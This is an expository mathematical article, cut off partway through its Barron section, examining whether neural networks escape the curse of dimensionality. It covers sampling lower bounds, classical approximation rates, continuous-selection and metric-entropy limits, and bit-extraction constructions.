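# Whether neural networks escape the curse of dimensionality

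## The curse of dimensionality and what a claim to escape it must state

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the computation a problem requires as the number of variables increases. A calculation that takes ten steps for one variable may take a hundred for two and ten billion for ten. The phrase comes from work on control problems in the 1950s. Mathematicians have since proved that for many tasks no method can avoid this growth.

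The resources needed to approximate a general smooth function grow exponentially with the number of variables. Neural networks do something very similar to this task when they map the pixels of an image to a label, and they often do it well. Many theorems show that networks can avoid the exponential growth, but they apply to different kinds of functions and use different measures of resources, so comparing them requires exact definitions.

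### Approximating a function with a network

Function approximation means finding a computable function that stays close to a target function $f$, which takes $d$ numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ and returns one number. In machine learning, $f$ is known only through examples of inputs with their (possibly noisy) outputs. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) gives the standard example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so $d=784$, and there are 50,000 training examples.

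Neural networks are one family of substitutes. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ of one variable, called the activation function, so it computes $x\mapsto\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. Most of the theorems use the ReLU activation, $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$. A shallow network has one layer of neurons between input and output, and returns a weighted sum of their values plus a constant. A deep network has several such layers, each feeding the next. The letter $N$ stands for the number of adjustable parameters, which are the weights and added constants. A shallow network with $d$ inputs and $m$ neurons has $N=m(d+2)+1$ parameters. For MNIST images, where $d=784$, a shallow network with 1,000 neurons has 786,001.

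Universal approximation theorems, the best known of which date from the late 1980s, concern what neural networks can represent. If the activation function is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function on a closed bounded region and any error $\varepsilon>0$, some shallow network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere on that region. The theorems do not bound the number of neurons, which is finite but may be a hundred or $5^d$. Petersen and Zech (2025) make this point about efficiency in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. They also present a result in which a network of fixed size reaches any accuracy with one specially built activation function, and they take it as a reason to interpret universality with caution.

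"Within $\varepsilon$" needs a definition too. Uniform error is the largest gap between $f$ and its substitute over all inputs $x$. Mean-square error averages the squared gap over inputs, usually weighted by the data distribution, so large errors on rare inputs may add little to it. Whichever error is used, nearly all the theorems are worst-case over functions, meaning that their bound holds for every $f$ in a stated set, the function class, and not just for a typical member.

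### Bellman's tables

Richard Bellman encountered the curse of dimensionality as a shortage of computer memory. He had founded dynamic programming, which solves a many-step decision problem backwards from its last step. The method requires storing a function that gives the best achievable outcome from each possible state of the system. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, described the usual way to store this function, by tabulating its values at $M$ settings of each variable. With $d$ variables, the table has $M^d$ entries. They rated the approach extremely efficient for one variable and feasible for two. At $M=100$ and $d=3$, the table has a million entries, which was too many for the computers of the day.

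In *Lifting the Curse of Dimensionality*, Kuo and Sloan credit Bellman with coining the phrase. Ellis's 2024 lecture notes, *The Curse of Dimensionality*, trace it to the preface of a 1956 technical report, where Bellman groups such difficulties "under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'".

In 1959 Bellman and Dreyfus also proposed replacing the table with the coefficients of a polynomial fitted to the function. For five variables the table needs $10^{10}$ entries, while a polynomial of degree 5 has 252 coefficients and one of degree 10 has 3,003. This helps only if a polynomial of low degree fits the function well, which they tested numerically only in one variable. It also saves memory but not time, because their rule for computing the coefficients evaluates the function at about $R$ points for degree $R$, and the obvious extension to $d$ variables evaluates it at about $R^d$. How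 far the method escapes the curse therefore depends on what one assumes about the function and which resource one counts.

The figure $M^d$ is a fact about tables. It leaves open whether some better method could manage with far fewer values of the function.

### Hiding a bump between the sample points

If all one knows about the function is that it changes slowly, no such method exists, and the proof is short. Take the functions on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ that satisfy

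$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|x-y\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-y_i| .$$

These are the Lipschitz functions with constant 1 in the maximum norm, so between two points $f$ changes by no more than the largest change in any single coordinate. A method may evaluate $f$ at $n$ points of its choice and must return an approximation $P$. The question is how large $n$ must be to guarantee a uniform error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every $f$ in the class.

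Suppose $n<(1/2\varepsilon)^d$. Around each sample point, mark off all points within distance $\varepsilon$. In the maximum norm this region is a cube of side $2\varepsilon$, with volume $(2\varepsilon)^d$. The $n$ cubes together have volume at most $n(2\varepsilon)^d$, which is less than 1, so they cannot fill the unit cube, and some point $c$ lies at a distance $r>\varepsilon$ from every sample. Put a bump there:

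$$g(x)=\max(0,\;r-\|x-c\|_\infty).$$

The functions $g$ and $-g$ both belong to the class and equal zero at every sample point, but at $c$ they equal $r$ and $-r$. The method receives $n$ zeros in both cases, so it returns the same $P$. Since $g(c)$ and $-g(c)$ are $2r$ apart, $P(c)$ must differ from at least one of them by at least $r>\varepsilon$. Choosing each point based on the earlier values does not help, because those values are all zero.

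This bound is tight. When $1/2\varepsilon$ is a whole number, we can divide the unit cube into $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$ smaller cubes of side $2\varepsilon$ and approximate the function on each by its value at the centre. The error is then at most $\varepsilon$, so the number of samples required is exactly $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the count is $5^d$, which is 5 samples for one variable, about 9.8 million for $d=10$ and about $8\times10^{69}$ for $d=100$. These samples reduce the guaranteed error only fivefold, since a single sample at the centre of the unit cube already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. For a function of 784 pixels, the count would be about $10^{548}$ if we could assume only the Lipschitz condition. Networks learn MNIST from 50,000 images without contradicting the theorem because the function behind handwritten digits is far from the worst one in the class.

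A bump like $g$ is so narrow that it would barely change an average over all inputs. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of how many function values such problems require, instead uses a "fooling function" with bumps throughout the domain. Its value at $x$ is the distance to the nearest sample point, so it is Lipschitz and is zero at every sample. Cubes of side $(1/2n)^{1/d}$ centred on the $n$ samples cover at most half the domain, and on the rest the function is at least half that side length. Its average is therefore at least $\tfrac18 n^{-1/d}$, so guaranteeing an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least $(1/8\varepsilon)^d$ samples. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is $1.25^d$, or about 5 billion for $d=100$. This is far less than $8\times10^{69}$ (the 8 in the formula is not the best possible), but the growth is still exponential in $d$.

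The numbers also depend on how one measures distance. The class is larger under Euclidean distance than under the maximum norm, because the Euclidean distance between two points is always at least as large as the maximum-norm distance. The volume argument still works with balls in place of cubes. Because a ball of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions has a far smaller volume than the cube around it, the count for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=100$ rises to at least $4\times10^{139}$.

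Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality for some tasks, such as estimating the integral of $f$. The mean of $n$ values at random points has a root-mean-square error of at most $\|f\|_2/\sqrt n$, where $\|f\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of $f$. For functions with $\|f\|_2\le1$, this error is at most 0.1 with a hundred samples in any dimension. Krieg and Ullrich report a result from Kunsch's 2017 dissertation that the number of samples randomised methods need for uniform approximation of the whole function still grows exponentially with dimension, even when $f$ has infinitely many derivatives and all of them stay below 1 in size. For mean-square error, randomness does remove the exponential growth for some classes of functions. The entry *Curse of dimension* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics says that many problems that are intractable in the worst case stay intractable when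 one allows randomness or averages over the functions.

Rust, Traub and Wozniakowski (2002), in *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points*, studied a class of problems that includes the central equation of dynamic programming, Bellman's own subject. They showed that without further restrictions, the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with dimension, whatever the method.

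### The two classical rates

Lipschitz functions may have kinks, and one would expect smoother functions to need less. They do, though the gain shrinks as $d$ grows.

Let $f$ have $s$ derivatives, all of moderate size. Cut the unit cube into small cubes of side $h$ and replace $f$ on each by its Taylor polynomial of degree $s-1$. The error is of order $h^s$, and there are $h^{-d}$ cubes, each with its own handful of coefficients. A budget of $N$ parameters therefore allows $h$ of order $N^{-1/d}$, and the error is of order

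$$N^{-s/d}.$$

This is the classical approximation rate, the speed at which the best achievable error falls as the number of parameters grows. Deep ReLU networks match it up to logarithmic factors. The next section covers how far any method with $N$ parameters could beat this rate.

Noisy samples bring in a second rate. Suppose one has $n$ examples $y_i=f(x_i)+\text{noise}$ at random points and fits a separate polynomial on each small cube by least squares. Small cubes keep the approximation error low, with a square of order $h^{2s}$. But each cube then holds only about $nh^d$ samples over which to average out the noise, and this adds a squared error of order $1/(nh^d)$. The two contributions balance at $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, where the squared error is of order

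$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method achieves a better rate over the whole class. Statisticians call this best guaranteed rate the minimax rate.

For $s=2$ and $d=100$, the exponent is $4/104$, or $1/26$, so halving the squared error takes $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times as much data. The table gives the factors for other dimensions, again with $s=2$.

| Number of inputs $d$ | Factor in parameters $N$ that halves the squared error | Factor in samples $n$ that halves the squared error |
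|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 100 | 34 million | 67 million |
| 784 | $10^{59}$ | $2\times10^{59}$ |

More smoothness makes up for more inputs only if $s$ grows in proportion to $d$. A function of one variable with two derivatives has the fast rate $n^{-4/5}$, but a function of 100 variables needs 200 derivatives for the same exponent.

### Defining the curse and its absence

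A rate describes how the error changes as $N$ or $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, and it doesn't include the constant in front, which may depend on $d$. Suppose a theorem bounds the error by $C_dN^{-1/2}$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ by that bound takes $N=(C_d/\varepsilon)^2$ parameters. If $C_d=2^d$, that is $4^d/\varepsilon^2$, which grows exponentially in $d$ even though the exponent of $N$ in the bound doesn't depend on $d$.

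This can happen with natural classes, such as the earlier example of functions whose derivatives of every order stay below 1 in size. For any fixed $d$, the best uniform error falls faster than every power of $1/n$. But as Krieg and Ullrich recount, Novak and Woźniakowski proved in 2009 that any uniform error below 1 requires at least $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ samples, which is about $10^{15}$ for $d=100$.

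The formal definitions therefore treat cost as a function of $\varepsilon$ and $d$ together. Given a function class $F_d$ for each $d$, an error norm and a resource, let $\mathrm{cost}(\varepsilon,d)$ be the least amount of the resource that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every function in $F_d$. Krieg and Ullrich's definitions, with "cost" in place of their number of samples, are as follows.

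- The problem has the curse of dimensionality if, for some fixed error $\varepsilon_0>0$, there are constants $C,\delta>0$ with $\mathrm{cost}(\varepsilon_0,d)\ge C(1+\delta)^d$ for all $d$.
- The problem is tractable (in full, polynomially tractable) if there are constants $C,q,r>0$ with $\mathrm{cost}(\varepsilon,d)\le C\,d^{\,q}\varepsilon^{-r}$ for all $d$ and all $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

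The Lipschitz class meets the first definition with $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, $C=1$ and $\delta=4$. A problem suffers from the curse if its complexity grows exponentially with dimension at a single error level, whereas tractability requires a bound that holds at every error level and in every dimension with the same three constants. A problem can therefore avoid the curse without being tractable. For example, a complexity of $\varepsilon^{-2}e^{\sqrt d}$ grows too slowly for the curse and too fast for tractability.

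A claim to escape the curse must state its dependence on $d$ explicitly. At the classical rate $N^{-s/d}$, reaching error $\varepsilon$ requires $N$ of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, which is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for any fixed $d$, even though the power is 50 when $d=100$ and $s=2$.

Whether a problem has the curse also depends on exactly how $F_d$ is defined. Krieg and Ullrich cite a 2014 result of Vybíral on a different class of infinitely smooth functions. Vybíral bounded a weighted sum of all the derivatives of each order instead of bounding every derivative separately, and uniform approximation on this class does not have the curse. Both classes contain only infinitely smooth functions, so infinite smoothness alone does not determine whether the curse occurs.

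### Three sources of error

If a function class is tractable in the number of network parameters, then for every function in the class there is a network of moderate size that approximates it well. Using that network still requires finding it from data.

The risk $R(P)$ of a network $P$ is its expected squared error $|P(x)-y|^2$ on a fresh example, and $\hat R(P)$ is its average squared error on the $n$ training examples. Mhaskar and colleagues note that when the target $f(x)$ is the mean of $y$ given $x$, $R(P)$ equals the variance of the noise plus the mean-square distance between $P$ and $f$. No network can reduce the noise variance, so the quantity of interest is $R(P)-R(f)$.

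Now let $H_N$ be the set of networks with $N$ parameters and a chosen layout, and let $\tilde P$ be the network in it that training actually produces. Then

$$R(\tilde P)-R(f)\;\le\;\inf_{P\in H_N}\mathbb E|P-f|^2\;+\;2\sup_{P\in H_N}|R(P)-\hat R(P)|\;+\;\Big[\hat R(\tilde P)-\inf_{P\in H_N}\hat R(P)\Big].$$

The proof replaces true risk by training error once for $\tilde P$ and once for the best network in $H_N$. Each replacement adds at most one supremum, which gives the factor 2. The three terms are the approximation error (how close the best network of this size comes to $f$), the estimation error (how far performance on $n$ examples can differ from performance in general) and the optimisation error (how far training stops short of the best fit to the examples). Petersen and Zech organise their textbook under the same three headings.

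An approximation theorem controls only the first term. Increasing $N$ shrinks that term, but the classical bounds on the second term grow with the complexity of $H_N$, roughly $N$, relative to $n$. These bounds become uninformative when a network has more parameters than training examples, which Petersen and Zech describe as typical in practice. For the third term, the training error is generally not a convex function of the parameters, so gradient descent, the usual training method, has no general guarantee of reaching the best fit.

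The bump argument shows that with fewer than $5^d$ exact samples, any method has an error of more than 0.1 on some Lipschitz function, no matter how small a network could represent that function. Escaping the curse in $N$ therefore does not imply escaping it in $n$, and neither gives a bound on computing time.

### What a claim has to specify

Anyone who says that neural networks escape the curse of dimensionality should be able to answer these questions.

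1. For which function class? The answer has to include the numerical bounds that define the class and how they change with $d$, since "norm at most 1" can be a mild condition on functions of two variables and a drastic one on functions of a hundred.
2. In which error norm? If the error is an average over inputs, the weighting matters: the uniform distribution on a cube and the distribution of real photographs put their weight in very different places.
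3. Which resource does the theorem count? Candidates include neurons, parameters, the bits needed to store the parameters, samples and arithmetic operations.
4. How do the constants depend on $d$? Many theorems contain "a constant depending only on $d$ and $s$", a phrase compatible with anything from $d$ to $d^d$.
5. How many samples does it take to pin the network down, and are they exact values at chosen points or noisy values at random ones?
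6. Which algorithm finds the network, and in how many steps? Some proofs compute the weights from full knowledge of $f$, and others show only that suitable weights exist.
7. Do real tasks lie in the class? No theorem can settle this. It takes measurements on actual images, texts or physical systems, and for many function classes it is not obvious what one would measure.

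## Limits for smooth functions, in parameters and in bits

The classical rate $N^{-s/d}$ came from one method, piecewise polynomials. The bump argument limits every method that works from sample values, but a network's weights need not be sample values and could in principle encode any information about the target. Suppose someone knows the target $f$ completely and may choose any $N$ numbers to describe it. How small an error can they guarantee for every $f$ with $s$ derivatives of moderate size?

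### The theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, answered this under one assumption. Their framework splits any method with $N$ parameters into two maps. An encoder $a$ turns the target into $N$ numbers, and a decoder $M$ turns $N$ numbers into a function. For a network, $M$ is the architecture and $a$ is whatever procedure picks the weights. Let $K$ be the class of functions on the unit cube whose derivatives up to order $s$ are all at most 1 in size. If $a$ is continuous, so that a small change in the target changes the parameters only a little, then

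$$\sup_{f\in K}\|f-M(a(f))\|_\infty\;\ge\;c\,N^{-s/d},$$

where $c>0$ depends only on $s$ and $d$. The decoder can be anything at all: polynomials, or networks of any depth with any activation function.

Geuchen and Voigtlaender (2023) give the full proof, which extends the bump argument, in *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks*. They divide the cube into more than $N$ equal cells of side $1/n$, put a bump of height $h$ in each, and consider all sums of these bumps with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, at least one of which equals $\pm1$. The $s$-th derivatives of each bump are of order $hn^s$, so all these sums stay in $K$ if $h$ is a small enough multiple of $n^{-s}$, which is of order $N^{-s/d}$.

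The functions form the surface of a box with more than $N$ dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from such a surface into $N$ numbers must send some pair of opposite points to the same place. (The best-known case is that, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and pressure.) So there is a function $g$ on the surface with $a(g)=a(-g)$. As in the bump argument, the decoder returns the same function for $g$ and $-g$, so it misses one of them by at least $h$.

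For Lipschitz functions the constant is explicit. The cube can be divided into $5^d$ cells of side 0.2, with a pyramid of height 0.1 in each. Every combination of these pyramids is still Lipschitz with constant 1 in the maximum norm, so any method with fewer than $5^d$ continuously chosen parameters has an error of at least 0.1 on some function. This matches the count for samples in the previous section, because recording the values of $f$ at fixed points is a continuous encoder.

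Extra smoothness does not help in high dimension. Geuchen and Voigtlaender proved that, for the infinitely smooth functions on $[-1,1]^d$ with every derivative at most 1 in size, $2^d-1$ continuously chosen parameters still leave an error of 1, which is no better than returning zero for every function. Their proof replaces the bumps with polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable. These form a space of dimension $2^d$, and none of their derivatives exceeds the polynomial's largest value in size.

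Networks attain the classical rate. Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) constructs deep ReLU networks with about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ continuously chosen weights, while the 1989 theorem gives a lower bound of $c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. Shallow networks with smooth activations match the lower bound without the logarithmic factor. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that networks are optimal on this class and still suffer from the curse. Mhaskar and colleagues argue that, because the decoder is arbitrary, the curse comes entirely from the selection of parameters and the type of network is irrelevant. In their view, the only remedy is to assume something else about the target.

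### How natural is continuous selection?

All of this depends on the encoder being continuous. Geuchen and Voigtlaender justify that assumption by arguing that training by gradient descent applies continuous operations to samples of the target. This is true for smooth activations with a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps. It is only approximately true for ReLU networks, because the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in the data can change a gradient abruptly. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova's *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives a more practical reason to require continuity. If a small change in a parameter produces a large change in the output, nobody can fit that parameter to a given $f$.

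However, Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved in 1999 that the best weights for a network of given size do not in general depend continuously on the target, even for shallow networks. Their result is compatible with the theorem, because a continuous rule can pick weights that are nearly as good as the best ones. But someone constructing a network on paper can ignore continuity. This gains at most a logarithmic factor for shallow networks with the sigmoid activation $1/(1+e^{-t})$, as Geuchen and Voigtlaender show, but much more for deep ReLU networks.

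### Networks that beat the rate

*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) collects the results. Yarotsky showed in 2018 that ReLU networks of constant width and growing depth reach an error of order $N^{-2s/d}$, twice the exponent in the 1989 theorem. Shen, Yang and Zhang refined this to $(WL)^{-2s/d}$ for width $W$ and depth $L$, and Siegel extended it in 2023 to broader smoothness classes. Such a network has $N \approx W^2L$ parameters, so the refined rate equals $(NL)^{-s/d}$. The gain comes from depth, since this is the classical rate if $L$ stays fixed.

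Doubling the exponent does not remove the curse. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/2s}$ parameters instead of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, so for Lipschitz functions of 100 variables, the power of $1/\varepsilon$ falls from 100 to 50.

Other activation functions remove the curse if one counts only parameters. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width*, allow each neuron to apply either ReLU or the floor function $\lfloor t\rfloor$, which rounds down to a whole number. For any whole numbers $p$ and $q$, a network of width $\max(d,5p+13)$ and depth $64dq+3$ approximates every function with Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ (in Euclidean distance) to within $3\lambda\sqrt d\,p^{-\sqrt q}$. For $d=100$, $\lambda=1$, $p=18$ and $q=4$, the error is below 0.1 and the network has about 270 million parameters. Any method based on samples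 needs at least $4\times10^{139}$ samples to reach the same error for the same class.

Mao and Xu's most extreme example has three parameters:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big).$$

Functions of this form come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[0,1]$. Let $\theta_3=k$ for a large whole number $k$. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $\lfloor kx\rfloor$ steps through $0,1,\dots,k-1$ (reaching $k$ only at the endpoint), so the function is constant on $k$ short intervals, with height $\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos j)$ on interval $j$. The numbers $\cos 0,\cos 1,\cos 2,\dots$ satisfy no nontrivial linear relation with integer coefficients. By a theorem of Kronecker, a single value of $\theta_2$ can therefore set all the heights at once, by bringing the angles $\theta_2\cos j$ close to any prescribed list, up to multiples of $2\pi$.

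That number is enormous, because if a random angle gives an acceptable height with probability $p$, then a random $\theta_2$ gets all $k$ heights right with probability about $p^k$, and the search has to cover values up to about $p^{-k}$. Writing down such a $\theta_2$ takes about $k\log_2(1/p)$ bits, the same as a table of the $k$ heights. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem builds functions of many variables from functions of one, so a fixed number of parameters is enough in any dimension.

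### Packing many values into one weight

Deep ReLU networks beat the classical rate by a similar trick, known as bit extraction. In the simplest case, a Lipschitz function $f$ of one variable, continuous selection cannot do better than an error of order $1/N$, but the construction below reaches order $1/N^2$ with a constant multiple of $N$ parameters.

1. Divide $[0,1]$ into $N$ intervals and each interval into $N$ cells. This makes $N^2$ cells of width $1/N^2$.
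2. Round the value of $f$ at the left end of each cell down to a multiple of $1/N^2$. Since $f$ is Lipschitz, the rounded values of neighbouring cells differ by $-1$, 0 or $+1$ units.
3. In each interval, write these differences as a string of digits, with 0, 1 and 2 standing for $-1$, 0 and $+1$. Read the string as one number in base 3, $w=0.t_1t_2\dots t_N$. The interval now needs only two stored numbers: its starting value and $w$.
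4. Given $x$, the first part of the network finds the right interval and looks up its two numbers. This takes a multiple of $N$ parameters.
5. A chain of $N$ identical stages then decodes $w$. Each stage multiplies the number by 3, reads off the whole-number part as the next digit, subtracts that digit, and adds the corresponding difference to a running total if $x$ lies beyond that cell. A stage needs a fixed number of neurons.

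ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot compute a whole-number part exactly. They can use a steep ramp instead, such as $[\sigma(t-1+\delta)-\sigma(t-1)]/\delta$, which equals 0 up to $t=1-\delta$ and 1 from $t=1$ onwards. A string of $N$ digits leaves gaps of at least $3^{-(N-1)}$ below each whole number, so $\delta=3^{-(N-1)}$ gives every digit correctly but requires weights as large as $3^{N-1}$. (The lookup in step 4 also uses ramps, and the narrow strips where they rise need a separate repair.) In $d$ dimensions the same scheme has $N$ blocks of $N$ cells, so the cells have side $N^{-2/d}$, which gives the doubled exponent.

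For $N=100$ there are 10,000 cells, and each $w$ has 100 base-3 digits, or about 158 bits. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant bits, enough for 15 of these digits. Each $w$ also depends discontinuously on $f$. A slight change in $f$ can change one rounded value and therefore the first digit of $w$, which moves $w$ by $1/3$. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) describes such rates as unsurprising, because a curve with a single parameter could wind through the function class and pass arbitrarily close to every member.

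The scheme stores $N$ weights of $N$ digits each for $N^2$ cells, or one digit per cell. It uses fewer parameters than the classical method but no fewer digits. Parameter count is a poor measure of storage whenever the parameters are real numbers of unlimited precision.

### Metric entropy

The natural alternative is to count bits. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ consists of all functions within $\varepsilon$ of its centre. The covering number $\mathrm{cov}(K,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of such balls needed to cover the class $K$, and the metric entropy of $K$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is $\log_2\mathrm{cov}(K,\varepsilon)$. Conversely, for a fixed number of bits $B$, $e_B(K)$ is the smallest radius at which $2^B$ balls cover $K$.

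This radius is the smallest worst-case error that any $B$-bit description can achieve. To achieve it, the encoder numbers the balls and sends the number of one that contains $f$, and the decoder returns that ball's centre. Conversely, a decoder that reads $B$ bits can return at most $2^B$ functions. If every $f$ in $K$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them cover $K$. The argument does not require continuity and applies to every method that runs on a digital computer.

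The pyramids from before show that the curse survives. Giving each of the $5^d$ pyramids a plus or minus sign produces $2^{5^d}$ Lipschitz functions, and any two of them differ by 0.2 somewhere. An approximation can therefore be within less than 0.1 of at most one of them, so describing a Lipschitz function to that accuracy takes at least $5^d$ bits. A network of fixed layout with 32-bit weights then needs at least $5^d/32$ parameters, however one chooses their values, which is about 3 trillion for 20 inputs.

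The same count with Euclidean distance shows that for $d=100$ the cube has room for at least $3\times10^{109}$ bumps of height 0.1, so specifying a function in the class takes at least that many bits. The floor network has 270 million parameters, so each must hold about $10^{101}$ bits on average. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no algorithm for finding such a network, since the floor function is flat between its jumps and gives ordinary gradient descent no signal.

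Birman and Solomyak showed that $e_B$ is of order $B^{-s/d}$ for functions with $s$ derivatives. The exponent is the same as in the classical result, which counts parameters instead of bits.

### Converting parameters to bits

Mao and Xu's aim is to compare methods by this measure. Suppose a method reaches an error of order $N^{-\alpha}$ with parameters no larger than $R$, and that moving every parameter by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $\Lambda\delta$. Keeping $\tau$ bits of each parameter moves it by about $R\,2^{-\tau}$. The rounding therefore does no harm once

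$$\tau\approx\log_2(R\,\Lambda\,N^{\alpha}),$$

and the method uses $B=N\tau$ bits in all. If $R$ and $\Lambda$ grow only like powers of $N$, then $\tau$ is of order $\log N$ and the conversion costs a logarithmic factor. The table gives the resulting rates in mean-square error, leaving out constants. Finite elements are the piecewise linear functions on a mesh that engineers use to solve differential equations, and the shallow networks in the table have fixed inner weights, so only the outer coefficients vary.

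| Method | Derivatives of the target | Error with $N$ parameters | Error with $B$ bits | Entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | $s$ | $N^{-s/d}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-s/d}$ | $B^{-s/d}$ |
| Finite elements | 2 | $N^{-2/d}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-2/d}$ | $B^{-2/d}$ |
| Shallow ReLU networks | $(d+3)/2$ | $N^{-1/2-3/2d}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-1/2-3/2d}$ | $B^{-1/2-3/2d}$ |
| Deep ReLU networks | $s$ | $N^{-2s/d}$ | $B^{-2s/3d}$ | $B^{-s/d}$ |

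The shallow networks' apparent escape from the curse depends on smoothness that grows with the dimension $d$. Their exponent, $1/2+3/(2d)$, stays above 1/2 in every dimension, but it equals $s/d$ with $s=(d+3)/2$. The target must therefore have more than half as many derivatives as it has inputs, and polynomials reach the same exponent on that class. Mao and Xu make a similar point about Barron functions, whose entropy also falls at this rate, and about sparse grids, a method for functions with bounded mixed derivatives. They attribute the good rates to small function classes rather than to anything special about the architecture.

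When size is counted in bits, the deep networks lose their advantage and do worse than the polynomials. In the construction Mao and Xu analyse, the weights may be as large as $2^{CL}$ for depth $L$, and an error in an early layer can grow by that factor in every later layer. Since $N$ is proportional to $L$, the sensitivity $\Lambda$ is exponential in $N^2$. Each weight then gets about $N^2$ bits, so the total $B$ is of order $N^3$ and the approximation rate $N^{-2s/d}$ becomes $B^{-2s/3d}$.

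This last row reflects the construction more than deep networks themselves, and Mao and Xu note that a finer construction might do better. One already exists for Lipschitz functions of one variable. In *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) redesigned bit extraction so that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, and proved that deep ReLU networks then use memory optimally, up to constant factors. They also showed that as bits are added to each weight, the error falls exponentially at first, then polynomially in a middle range where the networks are optimal, and then stops falling. They expect the results to extend readily to $d$ variables.

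The entropy argument also gives a limit without assuming continuous parameter selection. If a family's parameters and sensitivity grow at most polynomially in $N$, each parameter carries about $\log N$ useful bits, and the error on functions with $s$ derivatives cannot fall faster than $(N\log N)^{-s/d}$. *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) proves a related result, that ReLU networks are optimal for these functions among all families of controlled complexity.

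### How much the entropy limit settles

No method can beat the entropy limit, since this follows almost directly from the definition. Mao and Xu also conclude that "the fundamental limitation in approximation is not dimension", which goes too far. For Lipschitz functions, the entropy at a fixed accuracy is exponential in $d$, so the curse of dimensionality remains when we count bits.

Their rates also leave out constants that may depend on $d$, which can hide the curse in bits just as they do in samples. The infinitely smooth functions with all derivatives at most 1 are again an example. This class contains the unit ball of the $2^d$-dimensional space of polynomials that Geuchen and Voigtlaender used, and comparing volumes shows that covering this ball takes at least $2^{2^d}$ balls of radius 1/2. Encoding the class to within an error of 1/2 therefore takes at least $2^d$ bits, or about $10^{30}$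 for $d=100$.

Entropy measures only the length of a description. The encoder in the definition has access to $f$ at every point, and the decoder may use a list of $2^B$ functions. A small entropy therefore does not guarantee that anyone can find the right description from data or evaluate the function it describes in reasonable time.

Mao and Xu mostly pair each method with a class that suits it, but methods with equal limits can differ vastly on a shared class. The error of piecewise linear finite elements on a uniform mesh never falls faster than $N^{-2/d}$, however smooth the target. For $d=100$ and targets with $(d+3)/2$ derivatives, their error falls as $N^{-0.02}$, while that of the shallow networks falls as $N^{-0.515}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes $10^{50}$ times as many parameters with finite elements and about 90 times as many with the networks. Polynomials do well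 on that class but poorly on a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,w\cdot x+b)$, which a network represents exactly with $d+2$ numbers. Because of its kink, the neuron has only about $3/2$ derivatives in the mean-square sense, so for a typical direction $w$ in 100 dimensions the error of polynomials falls only about as fast as $N^{-0.015}$.

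## Barron functions and networks with one hidden layer

Networks' advantage over polynomials on a single ReLU neuron extends to averages of many neurons. This fact underlies the best-known theorem on networks and the curse of dimensionality, which the statistician Andrew Barron proved in 1993 for networks with one hidden layer.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, describes a function by the waves that add up to it. Suppose

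$$f(x)=\int_{\mathbb R^d}e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

Each vector $\omega$ stands for a wave that oscillates in the direction of $\omega$ with frequency $|\omega|$, and $|\hat f(\omega)|$ is the size of that wave. The function $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$. Barron's constant is

$$C_f=\int_{\mathbb R^d}|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

A wave's steepest slope is its size times its frequency, so $C_f$ adds up the steepest slopes of all the waves.

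The theorem covers any sigmoidal activation, meaning a bounded function $\sigma$ that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Let the inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$ around the origin, with any probability distribution $\mu$. Then for every $m$ there is a shallow network $f_m$ with $m$ neurons such that

$$\Big(\int|f-f_m|^2\,d\mu\Big)^{1/2}\le\frac{2rC_f}{\sqrt m}.$$

In a note added in proof, Barron halves the bound to $rC_f/\sqrt m$. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) points out that the difference $\max(0,t)-\max(0,t-1)$ is sigmoidal, so the bound carries over to ReLU networks with twice as many neurons.

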